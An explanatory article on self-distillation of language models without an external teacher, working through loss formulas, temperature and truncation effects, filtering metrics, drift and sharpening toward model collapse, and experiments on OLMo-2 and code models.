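# Self-distillation without an external teacher: whether it reinforces a model's own errors, and how filtering counters this

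## What is self-distillation without an external teacher?

Self-distillation means training a language model on its own output, either text it generated or the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. In ordinary distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher", usually a larger and more capable model. Self-distillation without an external teacher uses no second model and no answers written by human experts, so the model may learn its own mistakes. In *UniSD*, a comparison of several such methods, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training can consolidate useful abilities but can also amplify errors.

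Developers still have practical reasons to use self-distillation. A company whose model is already the best available has no stronger model to copy. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strong teacher is often unavailable when training aims to surpass existing models. Other developers could in principle copy a stronger model, but cost, access rules or licences hinder them. Human-written solutions are expensive. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).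 A developer that samples from a model it already has pays only for computation.

### Probabilities, sampling and the training loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

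Two sampling settings, temperature and truncation, affect the text a model generates. Temperature (T) raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, top-k with k = 2 removes the third token and rescales the original probabilities of the other two to 0.67 and 0.33. So the text a model generates for its own training can differ from its ordinary distribution even before anyone checks the answers.

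Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt x and a target answer y and adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02. A training step raises all three probabilities. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its current probability, so the token at 0.5 gets a push five times as strong as the token at 0.9. Because probabilities sum to one, raising a target token's probability lowers the combined probability of the alternatives by the same amount. The calculation is the same if y is a wrong answer that the model sampled, because the formula doesn't depend on whether y is true.

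### One round and its three variants

One pass of self-distillation, a round, goes as follows:

1. Collect prompts, for instance programming problems without solutions.
2. Freeze the current model and sample one or more answers to each prompt, at a chosen temperature and truncation.
3. Optionally apply a filter, a rule that decides which answers stay.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer.
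5. Stop, or treat the new model as the current one and begin again.

Some developers train on the model's samples without filtering them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, using one answer per problem without testing whether it is correct. The only inputs to such training are the prompts, the model and the sampling settings.

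With the filter, the model trains only on those of its own answers that passed a check. The check may compare answers with an answer key, as in the early method STaR, or run the generated code, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the model GLM-4.6 on records of its own multi-step work on 1,181 tasks, with and without a filter. The model's average score across five benchmarks was 0.405 before fine-tuning, 0.205 after training on unfiltered records, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. In this experiment, the filter mostly prevented damage, and the filtered model scored only 0.016 higher than the original.

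Privileged context is a different idea. The same model plays teacher and student, and the teacher's prompt contains information that the student's lacks. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, illustrate it with a school problem: find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. As student, the model receives only the problem and writes an attempt ŷ. As teacher, it receives the problem together with a reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, hence 14). The teacher writes nothing. It reads through the student's attempt and yields, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. Writing c for the privileged context, training minimises

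L(θ) = E [ (1/|ŷ|) Σₙ D( p(· | x, c, ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ₋₁) ) ]

where E averages over problems and over the student's attempts, and |ŷ| is the length of the attempt. D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the two agree. Only the student's side changes during an update. Were the teacher's side free to move as well, it could drift towards the student and ignore the extra context.

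The context can also be feedback on the model's own answer. In a small example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model answers with `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the same model acts as the teacher and gives less probability to the few tokens where the error occurs. Suppose that after `n` the student gives the plus sign 0.7 and the closing bracket 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then KL(teacher‖student) is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3), about 0.79, and training reduces it by moving the student's probability toward the bracket. The teacher's distribution provides a target probability for each alternative, whereas a sampled answer provides only one token to copy at each position.

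Whether this variant needs an external teacher depends on where c comes from. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) classes the variant under learning using privileged information, an older idea in which a learner gets help during training that it will not have in use. If the help is a worked solution, someone had to write or verify it, even though the student never imitates it directly. If the help is an error message from a failed program, getting it only requires a machine to run the program.

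Unlike the methods above, distillation from a stronger model can teach the student to do things it could not do before. The student either matches the teacher's token probabilities or imitates text that the teacher wrote (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, solved 0.76% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Training on bare questions and answers raised that to 3.43%, and training on reasoning written by three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The low starting score probably reflects answers in the wrong form as well as wrong answers. At that score, a filter on the small model's own output would have had only about eight correct answers in a thousand to keep. The drawback of a stronger teacher is that its ability limits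 the student's, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and this limit is the main problem for frontier models.

### Errors, artefacts and how to measure them

An error is an output that fails the task, such as answering 12 in the derivative problem because the model forgot the "+ 2". An artefact is a regularity in the output that does not serve the task, such as a pet phrase, a fixed length or misplaced confidence. For example, a model might reach 14 but add "Let me double-check that" to every solution, whether or not it then checks anything. A filter that compares final numbers with an answer key removes the solution that ends in 12 but keeps the one that reaches 14, including the added phrase.

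Artefacts can also enter through token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher's and student's probabilities differed most on a small set of stylistic tokens, and much less on mathematical ones, so style dominated the training signal. They therefore capped how much any single vocabulary entry can contribute to the loss.

The usual measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a problem, averaged over problems. To estimate pass@8, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) draws eight answers per question at temperature 1.0 with truncation off, then computes the fraction of questions with at least one correct answer. When k is large, researchers also call this measure "coverage".

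Whether training appears to improve a model can depend on the k in pass@k. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems and never the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 8, the first reaches 99.6% (1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.996), while the second stays at 50%. Training that makes a model more consistent can therefore raise pass@1 while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Song and Zheng report this effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. When the teacher's context included both a failed attempt and a successful one, average success over eight samples rose but pass@8 fell.

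A filter can be measured by its precision, recall and acceptance rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are correct, and a filter accepts 270 of the correct ones and 70 of the wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 270 out of 340, or 79%. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is 270 out of 300, or 90%. Its acceptance rate is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. Low precision lets errors into the training set, while low recall discards correct answers. Low recall does more harm if the filter tends to reject a particular kind of correct answer, since the model then gets little or no training on that kind.

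A filter's precision also depends on how often the model it checks is correct. If the same filter checks 1,000 answers to harder problems, and only 30 are correct, it accepts 27 correct answers and 97 wrong ones, so its precision falls to 22%.

### Where the worry comes from

Researchers in image classification encountered the problem of models reinforcing their own errors before it became pressing for language models. In pseudo-labelling, a network learns from a few labelled images, predicts labels for a large unlabelled collection, and then trains on its predictions as if they were true. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that this leads to confirmation bias, where the network fits its own incorrect labels, grows more certain of them as training proceeds, and becomes harder to correct.

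Their figures suggest that training a network on its own guesses tends to help when those guesses are mostly right and hurt when they are poor. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling from 4,000 labelled images gave an error rate of 11.4%, compared with 19.3% for a network trained on the labelled images alone. With 500 labelled images, the error rate was 52.4% with pseudo-labelling and 43.6% without it. These comparisons are rough because the paired figures come from slightly different set-ups.

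Two changes reduced the error with 500 labels to 13.7%. The first was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and so makes the network less confident. The second was including at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100, so that some labels always came from outside the network.

A result from the year before seems to suggest the opposite. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the first one's outputs. The second network was more accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, one network had an error rate of 17.69% and its successor 16.69%. That successor trained only on the first network's outputs, and adding the true labels raised the error rate slightly, to 16.93%. Further generations brought smaller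 and less consistent gains. But *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging the predictions of successive born-again networks worked less well than averaging those of networks trained independently from scratch.

One result from the same experiments helps explain how a network can improve by copying itself. Furlanello and colleagues also tried the procedure on small language models, where it worked only when the students kept training on the true next words as well. They tentatively suggest that this is because the image classifiers were right about nearly all of their training images, while the language models were far from fitting their training text. The image students therefore had few mistakes to copy, whereas a language model that answers new problems gets many of them wrong.

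## What does copying its own samples do to a model's errors in theory?

A language model doesn't necessarily get worse by training on its own samples, even when many of them are wrong. The effect depends on how many samples it trains on and on the sampling settings. To see why, suppose a question has only two possible answers, the model gives the wrong one 70% of the time, and no filter removes any samples.

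### Unlimited samples at temperature 1

Training on a sample pushes the model towards that answer with a strength proportional to one minus the answer's probability. If the model is wrong 70% of the time, a wrong sample pushes towards the wrong answer with strength 0.3, and a right sample pushes away from it with strength 0.7. Wrong samples are more common, but each right one pushes harder, so the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

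The same holds for any number of answers of any length. Write θₜ for the parameters of the model that generated the samples. The expected gradient at that model is

−Σ_y p_θₜ(y|x) ∇ log p_θ(y|x) = −∇ Σ_y p_θ(y|x) = −∇ 1 = 0

because p∇log p equals ∇p, and probabilities always sum to one. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRUM*, give this derivation as a reason not to expect automatic improvement from self-generated text. The starting model is in fact already at the bottom of the loss. The expected loss is a constant plus the KL divergence between the old model and the new one, and that divergence is smallest when the two are identical. Pure copying thus neither repairs an error nor worsens it, and the same goes for artefacts: a pet phrase that appears in 30% of answers stays at 30%.

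However, this cancellation requires sampling at temperature 1 without truncation and a loss that sums over all the tokens of the answer. Many training programs instead average the loss over the tokens of each example, as Long and colleagues do in their experiments. Each answer's contribution to the gradient is then divided by its length. The expected gradient becomes −∇E[1/length], so training moves the model towards short answers whether or not they are right. For example, if a 10-token answer and a 50-token answer each have probability 0.5, the average push towards the short one is 0.25/10 − 0.25/50 = 0.02 instead of zero.

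Adding privileged context deliberately breaks the cancellation, because the extra information gives the student a different distribution to move towards. The same is true in a variant described in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), where the teacher, rather than the student, writes the training text.

### Finite samples

A real round uses a limited number of samples, so the cancellation holds only on average. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 70%, the model draws ten answers, and training sets that probability to the wrong answer's share of the ten. The expected number of wrong answers is seven, but the model will sometimes draw nine or five, and the next round then starts from 90% or 50%. Later rounds have no tendency to return the probability to 70%.

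Let p be the wrong answer's share before a round and P its share after it. The number of wrong answers, nP, follows a binomial distribution, so P has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. It follows that

E[P(1 − P)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)

p(1 − p) measures how mixed the answers are and equals half the probability that two draws differ. It starts at 0.21, and its average is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. That average halves in between six and seven rounds with ten samples, and in about 693 rounds with 1,000 samples. As it approaches zero, only one answer remains. Since the expected share of the wrong answer stays at 70%, the wrong answer must be the one that remains in 70% of runs.

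Biologists call this process genetic drift. In the Wright–Fisher model, a population of fixed size replaces itself each generation by random copying, and each original gene copy has an equal chance of eventually replacing all the others (*Population genetics*, 2024). If seven of ten copies are wrong, there is a 70% chance that the population will end up with only wrong copies. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the same model to image generators that train repeatedly on their own pictures.

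The effect of drift on a test score is easier to see with many questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model's probability of answering correctly is 70% on 60 of them and 30% on the other 40. Average accuracy is 54%. Pass@8 is about 98%, because eight attempts nearly always solve a question from the larger group and solve one from the smaller group 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.942). If drift continues until each probability reaches 0 or 1, the model always answers about 54 of the questions correctly and never solves the rest. Average accuracy is still about 54%, but pass@8 has fallen from 98% to about 54%.

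Drift is the simplest case of model collapse, the degeneration of models that train on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish an early stage, in which rare outputs disappear, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. They prove the result above for any number of possible answers. They also prove that if each generation refits the mean and variance of a bell curve from a fixed number of samples, the variance goes to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

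Rare outputs disappear early because they may not appear in the samples. An answer with a probability of 3% has a 61% chance of being absent from 16 samples, and if the model is refit exactly to those samples, it can never produce an absent answer again. This clearly harms a model of human writing. For a question with one right answer, it could help or hurt, since the rare answer may be the mistake.

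Collapse can also be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that if an answer appears λ times in the original data, the chance of losing it within k rounds is at most e^(−λ/k). Over ten rounds, this bound is 5% for an answer that appears 30 times and 74% for one that appears three times. For the bell curve, the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. Drift alone therefore seems to be a small risk over a few rounds with a large sample, except where the right answer is already rare.

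These results assume that each round refits the probabilities exactly, but language models are trained in small gradient steps. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse that case in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. The sampled gradient is zero on average but still varies, so a step leaves the expected parameters unchanged and changes the expected probabilities only by terms in the square of the step size. They prove that the expected entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, falls with each step if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the update.

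That proviso matters because, in the two-answer example, entropy is concave in the log-odds only while the more probable answer has a probability below about 82%. At 95%, a random half-unit step up or down in the log-odds raises the average entropy slightly, from 0.199 to 0.208. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a nearly certain model becomes more certain.

Huang, Yan and colleagues also trained a model away from all of its own samples. The theory predicts that entropy still falls on average, through rare but large drops, because the gradient has zero mean and nonzero variance. This is surprising, since the most probable answers get pushed down most often, which one would expect to spread the probabilities out. They observed such drops, which supports their view that sampling noise causes part of the loss of variety.

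### Sharpened samples

Sampling below temperature 1 changes the average itself. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. If training copies the resulting samples exactly, the new model has these odds at temperature 1, and the next round raises them to the same power again. At T = 0.5, each round squares the odds. A wrong answer at 70% has odds of 2.33 to 1, which become 5.4 to 1 and then 29.6 to 1, so its probability rises to 84% and then 97%. A right answer at 70% would rise by the same amounts, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right.

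Applied to the 100 questions, with unlimited samples, this gives:

| Rounds at T = 0.5 | Probability of the more likely answer | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 54% | 98% |
| 1 | 84% | 57% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 60% | 60% |

Someone who tracked only average accuracy would see an improvement every round. Meanwhile, on 40 of the questions, the expected number of attempts needed for a right answer goes from about three to about 880. This is the sense in which errors harden: a filter added later could only keep right answers that the model still produces. Truncation can finish the job. After two rounds the wrong answer alone covers more than 95% of the probability, so sampling with top-p at 0.95 removes the right answer completely. (A temperature above 1 flattens the odds instead, although combining it with truncation complicates the picture.)

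Average accuracy rises here only because the right answer is the more likely one on most questions. If the right answer instead had a 70% probability on 40 questions and 30% on the other 60, full sharpening would lower accuracy from 46% to 40%.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can gain probability without starting with a majority. Suppose it has 30% and seven different wrong answers have 10% each. One round at T = 0.5 raises the right answer to 56%, and a second raises it to 92%. Majority voting among samples also benefits when the wrong answers are split this way. Sharpening therefore tends to remove scattered errors and to entrench a misconception that produces the same wrong answer every time.

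Longer answers are more complicated because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely ways to continue, and after B only one, so each complete text that starts with A has a probability of 6%, while the single text that starts with B has 40%. Sampling token by token at T = 0.5 raises A's share to 69%. If the probabilities of whole texts are squared and renormalised instead, B's share rises to 82%. Whether "sharpening" favours A or B therefore depends on whether the training procedure is closer to sharpening each token or sharpening whole texts.

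Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use sharpening to explain why training without outside feedback could help at all, given that it can't add information. Their starting point is that a model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, while finding its most probable answer can be computationally intractable. Training could then make accessible something that was in the model but hard to extract. In their simplest version, an answer's score is its log-probability under the starting model, and training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

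p(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1 the exponent is 2, the same as temperature 0.5 applied to whole answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues also analyse a simpler procedure that draws N answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable, and fine-tunes on it. The number of samples needed depends on a coverage coefficient, which is 1 divided by the probability of the most probable answer, averaged over prompts. In the two-answer example it is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. For a 200-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9, it is about 1.4 billion. They prove that in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and uses their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. A variant that also accepts answers close to the most probable one needs fewer samples.

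Their argument depends on the assumption that more probable answers are better, and they offer some evidence for it. When the small model Phi-3.5-Mini attempted problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, its correct solutions had noticeably higher probability than its incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. But a correlation across many problems could hold even if the most probable answer were wrong on 40 questions in 100.

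The toy example's gain is also possible without training. Sampling the original model at a temperature near zero gives 60% accuracy, and anyone who needs variety can raise the temperature again. Training makes more sense when the good answers are long texts that token-by-token sampling rarely finds, because it does the search once instead of repeating it on every use.

The language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues involves sharpening as well as drift, although readers often take it to show the effect of plain copying. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then had each generation continue 64-token passages of the original text and trained the next generation on the continuations. They generated the continuations with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts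 text, was 34 for the model trained on real text and 20 to 28 points higher for models trained on generated text.

Later generations produced more and more text to which the first model would have given high probability, as sharpening predicts. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written. Neither drift nor exact sharpening can explain this second kind of text, because both only redistribute probability among existing outputs. Shumailov and colleagues point to two further sources of error, the limits of what a network can represent and the imperfections of the training procedure. Successive models can pass on and compound these errors. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) separates four sources of error in image generators and shows that one of them alone is enough to move a model progressively away from its data. Retaining 10% of the original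 text limited the damage in the OPT-125m experiment, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treat real data as a safeguard.

Sharpening can also narrow the range of correct answers, a change that pass@k doesn't measure. Long and colleagues prove that two models can have the same pass@k at every k even if one writes many different correct programs and the other writes only one. If a model has four equally likely correct programs, four correct samples contain an average of 2.7 different ones, compared with one for a model that always writes the same program. In their experiment, five rounds of unfiltered training at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95 raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 41.5% and lowered pass@64 from 72.0% to 70.4%. The average number of structurally different correct programs among 64 samples fell from 12.8 to 8.5. The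 pattern matches the table above, but it comes from a single training run of one small model, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

### Why copying can help without sharpening

The born-again image networks described earlier improved by copying full probability distributions, without low-temperature sampling. One explanation is regularisation, a penalty that training places on complicated functions. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses a model that fits a curve to data under such a penalty and then refits the curve to its own predictions. The predictions can be split into component patterns, and each fit multiplies a pattern by d/(c + d), where d is large for patterns that add little to the penalty and c is the strength of the penalty.

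Suppose one pattern has d = 9, another has d = 1, and c stays at 1 for simplicity (in the full analysis it changes each round). The first fit keeps 90% of the first pattern and 50% of the second. After three more rounds, 66% of the first remains and only 6% of the second. Losing the weak pattern improves the model if that pattern was noise in the data, but not if it was real. Mobahi and colleagues find that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, but that more rounds cause underfitting and the solution eventually collapses to zero. Without the penalty, c is zero and every factor is one, so copying changes nothing. This corresponds to the zero gradient in language models.

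Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyze when copying a teacher's predictions reduces error. In linear regression, the student has less variance, meaning error caused by random noise in the labels, but more bias, meaning error from shrinking the true signal. For example, if a coefficient's true value is 1 and a penalty halves the teacher's estimate, the teacher's expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25γ², where γ² is the label-noise variance. The student halves the estimate again, so its error is 0.56 + 0.06γ², which is lower than the teacher's only if γ² exceeds about 1.7. In their classification experiments, too, training purely on the teacher's predictions gave no gain when the labels were clean, and larger gains as more labels were corrupted.

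This should help a model that has memorised random mistakes in its training data. It is much less relevant to a misconception, which isn't random and doesn't average out. The regression results also assume labels from outside the model and a student trained on the same inputs as its teacher. A language model that writes answers to new problems has no such labels for those problems.

*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) shows that self-distillation in classification amounts to averaging labels among inputs with similar features. If most of the labels in a group of similar inputs are correct, the average corrects the rest. The benefit fades with further rounds. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) proves that a form of self-distillation in very wide networks can recover the true labels if inputs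 in the same cluster share the same true label. This condition is demanding, since a cluster of questions that look alike but need different answers would violate it.

### What changes in a large network

The two-answer calculations treat each prompt separately, but a large network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one changes its answers to others. This changes all the results except the zero-gradient one, which still holds because it concerns the whole parameter vector and applies to every prompt.

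Drift can be slower when questions are related, because training in effect pools their samples. If 100 questions with ten samples each were so closely related that training effectively fitted one probability to all 1,000 samples, the expected p(1 − p) would shrink by 0.1% a round instead of 10%. But the questions would share that probability, so a round that happened to draw too many wrong answers would make the model worse on all of them.

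If training on one question also affects the answers to others, sharpening can repair some errors as well as entrench them. In the earlier example, the right answer has a probability of 70% on 60 questions and 30% on the other 40. At T = 0.5, each of the 60 initially pushes towards right answers with a strength of 0.14, and each of the 40 pushes equally hard towards wrong ones. If training on a question moves the others in its group fully and those in the other group by a fraction r, the net push on the 40 is 0.14 × (60r − 40), which favours the right answers when r is more than two thirds. The errors repaired this way would be exceptions to a skill that the model mostly has, such as an occasional dropped minus sign, and accuracy could rise above the 60% ceiling in the table. If training on one group has little effect on the other, the errors become more entrenched, as before. If most of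 the related answers are wrong, the same spillover spreads the error to questions that the model used to get right.

No general theory predicts r for a real network, and theorems that treat one prompt at a time leave it out. Huang, Yan and colleagues designed a method to preserve the variety of correct answers during reinforcement learning, but it can't do so perfectly because an update on one text changes the probabilities of others.

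Real training also moves the model less than exact copying would. A single pass with a small learning rate moves it only part of the way to the sampled distribution, so errors may become entrenched more slowly than in the table. Zhang and colleagues used one sample per problem in their experiments. Exact refitting to those samples would make every answer certain after one round, which doesn't happen in real training.

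*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues more broadly that degradation is inevitable, but it counts any change in a model's predictions from training on its own output as forgetting. Under that definition, a model that went from answering 54% of questions correctly to 70% would also have forgotten something, so the argument can't show whether errors grow.

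## What happens in experiments that train on unfiltered samples?

Experiments with unfiltered samples have given conflicting results. Two general-purpose models became slightly worse after training on their own running text, while six models improved at programming after training on their own unchecked solutions. A similar recipe made another model worse at programming but better at mathematics and science. Small networks that learned addition from their own answers reached 100 digits in one version of the task and collapsed in another. All these experiments use the same kind of loss, so the differences must come from the text the models wrote, how researchers sampled it, or other details of training and testing.

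### Small losses on ordinary text

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested the simplest form of self-training. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family with published training text. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and then trained further on them. It wrote each passage either without a prompt or from a snippet of 3 or 64 tokens of its original training text.

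With no snippet, the 7B model's average over six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and 58.6 over three rounds. The 13B model's average fell from 65.3 to 64.5, 64.2 and 63.6. Across all snippet lengths, the total loss was between 0.9 and 2.2 points. These changes are small and have no error bars, but the average fell in every round of all six runs, which would rarely happen by chance. With no snippet, the 7B model lost only 0.4 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 3 points on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. This difference would fit the early disappearance of rare outputs, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

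The perplexity figures are less convincing. In the main results, the starting models have perplexities of 11.04 (7B) and 9.61 (13B) on the original corpus. In a control experiment, starting models with identical benchmark scores have perplexities of 11.43 and 10.50. The 13B discrepancy of 0.89 is larger than that model's net rise over three rounds, from 9.61 to 10.24. The 13B model's perplexity also improved to 9.32 in the first round, although the written summary says perplexity either stayed the same or got worse.

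Nakamura and colleagues also tested filtering by perplexity. They had the 7B model write three times as much text as it needed, then tried keeping the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 at the start. None of the filters improved on the starting model, though keeping the middle third may have prevented the small loss seen with unfiltered text. The filters used only the model's own predictions, with no outside check on whether the text was true.

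Training on a billion tokens of real text instead raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 or 66.3, depending on the corpus. The 13B model's average barely changed, staying at 65.3 with one corpus and slipping to 65.1 with the other, whereas a round of training on its own text lowered it by 0.8 points. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the original training text to the models' own text in most comparisons. By the third round, the 7B model's no-snippet text won only 1.4% of its comparisons.

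Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, since it covers only free-running text from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They mention no change to temperature or truncation. If the samples were unmodified, the expected gradient was close to zero, and the small decline is about what sampling noise would cause by slowly disturbing a well-trained model. Meta also saw no benefit from training its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output.

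### Large gains on programming problems

Zhang and colleagues at Apple got a very different result with a method they call simple self-distillation. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems and discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs. They fine-tuned models on the rest, then tested them on 131 LiveCodeBench v6 problems from February to May 2025, with ten attempts per problem.

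| Model | Sampling for training (temperature, top-k, top-p) | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Gain over the best untrained setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8, 20, 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1, 20, 0.95 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 42.4% | 55.3% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2, 20, 0.95 | 66.1% | 68.2% | 1.1 |
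| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2, none, none | 69.1% | 74.4% | – |

The gains were largest on medium and hard problems. On the hard ones, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. Over all problems, its pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger gain than in its pass@1. Pure sharpening would raise pass@1 but lower pass@5, so sharpening alone cannot explain these results.

The test is small, and Zhang and colleagues explored sampling settings on the same version of it. They also report results on 374 earlier problems, which are probably a fairer guide. On these, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points and Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 11.4, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained only 0.8 each. The gains for the two Qwen instruct models look solid, but those for some of the other models may be close to zero.

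### Locks, forks and the loss

The proposed explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", the context allows only one token, such as the value after `if n ==`, but many wrong tokens still have a little probability. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable, as when a function might begin with a loop or a recursive call, each leading to a different solution. Lowering the temperature makes wrong tokens less likely at locks but also discards good options at forks, and raising it has the opposite effect.

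Altered sampling can treat locks and forks differently. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the training samples used temperature 1.6 and top-p 0.8. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 98% and ten wrong ones have 0.2% each. Temperature 1.6 changes these to 83% and 1.7%. Top-p then keeps only the right token, because it already exceeds 80%. At a fork, suppose three good tokens have 50%, 30% and 15%, and five bad ones have 1% each. The temperature changes these to 38%, 28%, 18% and 3.3%. Top-p keeps the three good tokens, and rescaling gives them 45%, 33% and 21%. The model therefore trains on text in which the right token always appears at the lock and the three good tokens appear at more even rates at the fork.

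If the token given 98% probability at a lock is wrong, however, truncation removes the right one. The method therefore relies on the model's most probable tokens being mostly right where it is confident.

Zhang and colleagues show that the loss at each position splits into three terms and a constant:

L = −log K + (1 − T) · H(r) + T · KL(q ‖ r_T) + constant

T is the temperature of the training samples, and q is the distribution from which those samples come. K is the total probability that the model in training gives to the tokens that survived truncation. r is its distribution among those tokens, and r_T is r after applying temperature T. H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a measure of spread:

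H(r) = T/(T − 1) · log Σ r(v)^(1/T)

The first term falls as the model moves probability from the discarded tokens to the surviving ones. In the fork example, K starts at 0.95, so this term starts at 0.05. The second term's coefficient is negative when T is above 1, so training spreads probability more evenly among the surviving tokens, and positive when T is below 1, so training concentrates it. The third term keeps the relative probabilities of the surviving tokens close to those in the frozen original model.

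At T = 1 with no truncation, K is 1, the second term vanishes, and the third is already at its minimum, so the gradient is zero, as derived earlier. Any systematic change to the model therefore comes only from altering the temperature or truncation.

After training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct showed the predicted pattern. Its most probable tokens held more of the total probability than before, yet when Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature at test time, more tokens remained after truncation than in the original model. This supports their account, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from the change in the distributions.

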